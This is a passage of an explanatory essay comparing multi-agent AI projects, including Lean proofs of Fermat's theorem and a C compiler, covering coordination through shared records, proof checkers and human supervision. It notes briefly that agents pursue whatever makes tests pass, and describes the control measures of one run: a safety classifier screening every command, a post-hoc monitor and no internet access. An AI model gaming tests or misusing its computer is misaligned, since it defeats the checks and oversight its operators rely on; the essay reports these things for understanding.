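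The checker also doesn't measure how tidy the work is. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, it estimated that about two in five theorem statements were word-for-word repeats of statements in other files. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Using separate files had kept agents from interfering with one another's work, but it led to a lot of duplication. A later update of Lean and its standard library required changes to 26% of the proof files.

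The checker can also find problems in people's work. Rewriting the classification in Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many minor errors. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Axiom used a different approach.

Test suites play a similar role in programming but are much weaker than proofs, which cover every case. A program that passes 10,000 tests may fail the next one. According to the summary of Carlini's project, tests have to be nearly perfect because agents pursue whatever makes them pass. GCC helped by providing a correct result for comparison even where no one had written a test. Research assistants have no comparable reference to check their work against. A missing source doesn't produce an error message, which is one reason Anthropic's developers found that failure so hard to trace.

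### What the designs have in common

| Project | Agents | Who divided the work | Where the world state lived | Time and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | One lead, usually 3 to 5 workers | The lead | The lead's context and a saved plan | 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds | Planners in layers | A shared repository | About a week |
| C compiler | 16 | Each agent chose for itself | A shared repository | Two weeks, about $20,000 |
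| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | The agents, with priorities from a researcher | Prove2Me's graph of statements | 11 days, 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | The lead | A database and a repository | 28.7 hours, about 2 billion output tokens |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | Axiom's staff, with a blueprint | The blueprint and the Lean code | 24 days |

In four of the six projects, a lead agent, a layer of planners or a group of people divided the work. In the other two, a list of unfinished work partly replaced the coordinator. The compiler agents could see from failing tests what was left to do, and Prove2Me listed the statements ready for a proof. A team can apparently manage without a coordinator if every agent can see a reliable list of this kind. Cursor's flat team also had a list, but the agents maintained it themselves and could choose the easy items.

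All the projects except the research system kept the world state outside the agents' contexts. Their agents coordinated largely through files, databases or graphs rather than messages. Each agent looks up only the entries it needs, which avoids much of the reading that limits a large peer-to-peer team.

Some teams still use direct messages. Agents in the first Fermat project used them to pass on work and report mistakes. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a hybrid feature of Anthropic's coding tool, in which a lead delegates to teammates who also coordinate with one another. In these cases, agents seem to use messages for requests and objections and the record for facts.

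### Where people supervise

People rarely approve individual steps in these projects. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people as setting the strategy while Claude carries it out. In the first Fermat project, Peng occasionally gave instructions about which theorem to finish next. People wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the surrounding software. When FormaTheoria reaches a doubtful passage in the literature, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

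No researcher steered the second Fermat project. Its software automatically sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents had no internet access. These measures guard against harmful behaviour that Lean wouldn't detect, such as an agent misusing the computer it runs on while writing a valid proof.

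A person who monitors several agents directly can easily become the bottleneck. The programmer Kent Beck describes having to watch which agent was doing what, decide when to interrupt, and remember things the software should have tracked. He doubts that a swarm is the answer and would rather ask for a result and be told what it would cost. A shared record also reduces the supervisor's work, because they can read the state of the project without questioning each agent.

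### Success without a comparison

The results are mostly easy to trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Fermat proof by rerunning it through Lean, whatever interest Anthropic has in the outcome. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, called it an extraordinary achievement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only about what formalisation can now do.

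It is much harder to tell how much the team's structure contributed. Between the first and second Fermat proofs, Anthropic changed the model, the number of agents, the coordination software, the role of the researcher and the material supplied at the start. Any of these could have shortened the work. The agents' recovery after they moved to Prove2Me is better evidence that a shared record matters, because the same project had been failing without it. But the second team succeeded with an ordinary database, so Prove2Me's particular design may not have been essential.

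The accounts also come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic published the 1,000-agent run on the day it launched the model the agents used, and *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) calls it a show of strength in a race with competitors. Peng, who designed Prove2Me, now works at Anthropic. Cognition was selling a single agent when it warned against teams.

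Companies have little reason to describe failed projects. These accounts mention failures mainly as steps toward a working design, such as Cursor's locks or the first attempts at Fermat. If other companies gave a large team a lead agent and a shared database and the project failed, they probably wouldn't publish the result. The designs could also be alike because builders read one another's posts, or because most of these teams ran on Claude.

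The evidence is also limited because five of the six projects produced programs or proofs, which a computer can check while the agents work. If a company had a thousand agents write a business strategy, they would have a shared record, but no program could identify the errors in it.
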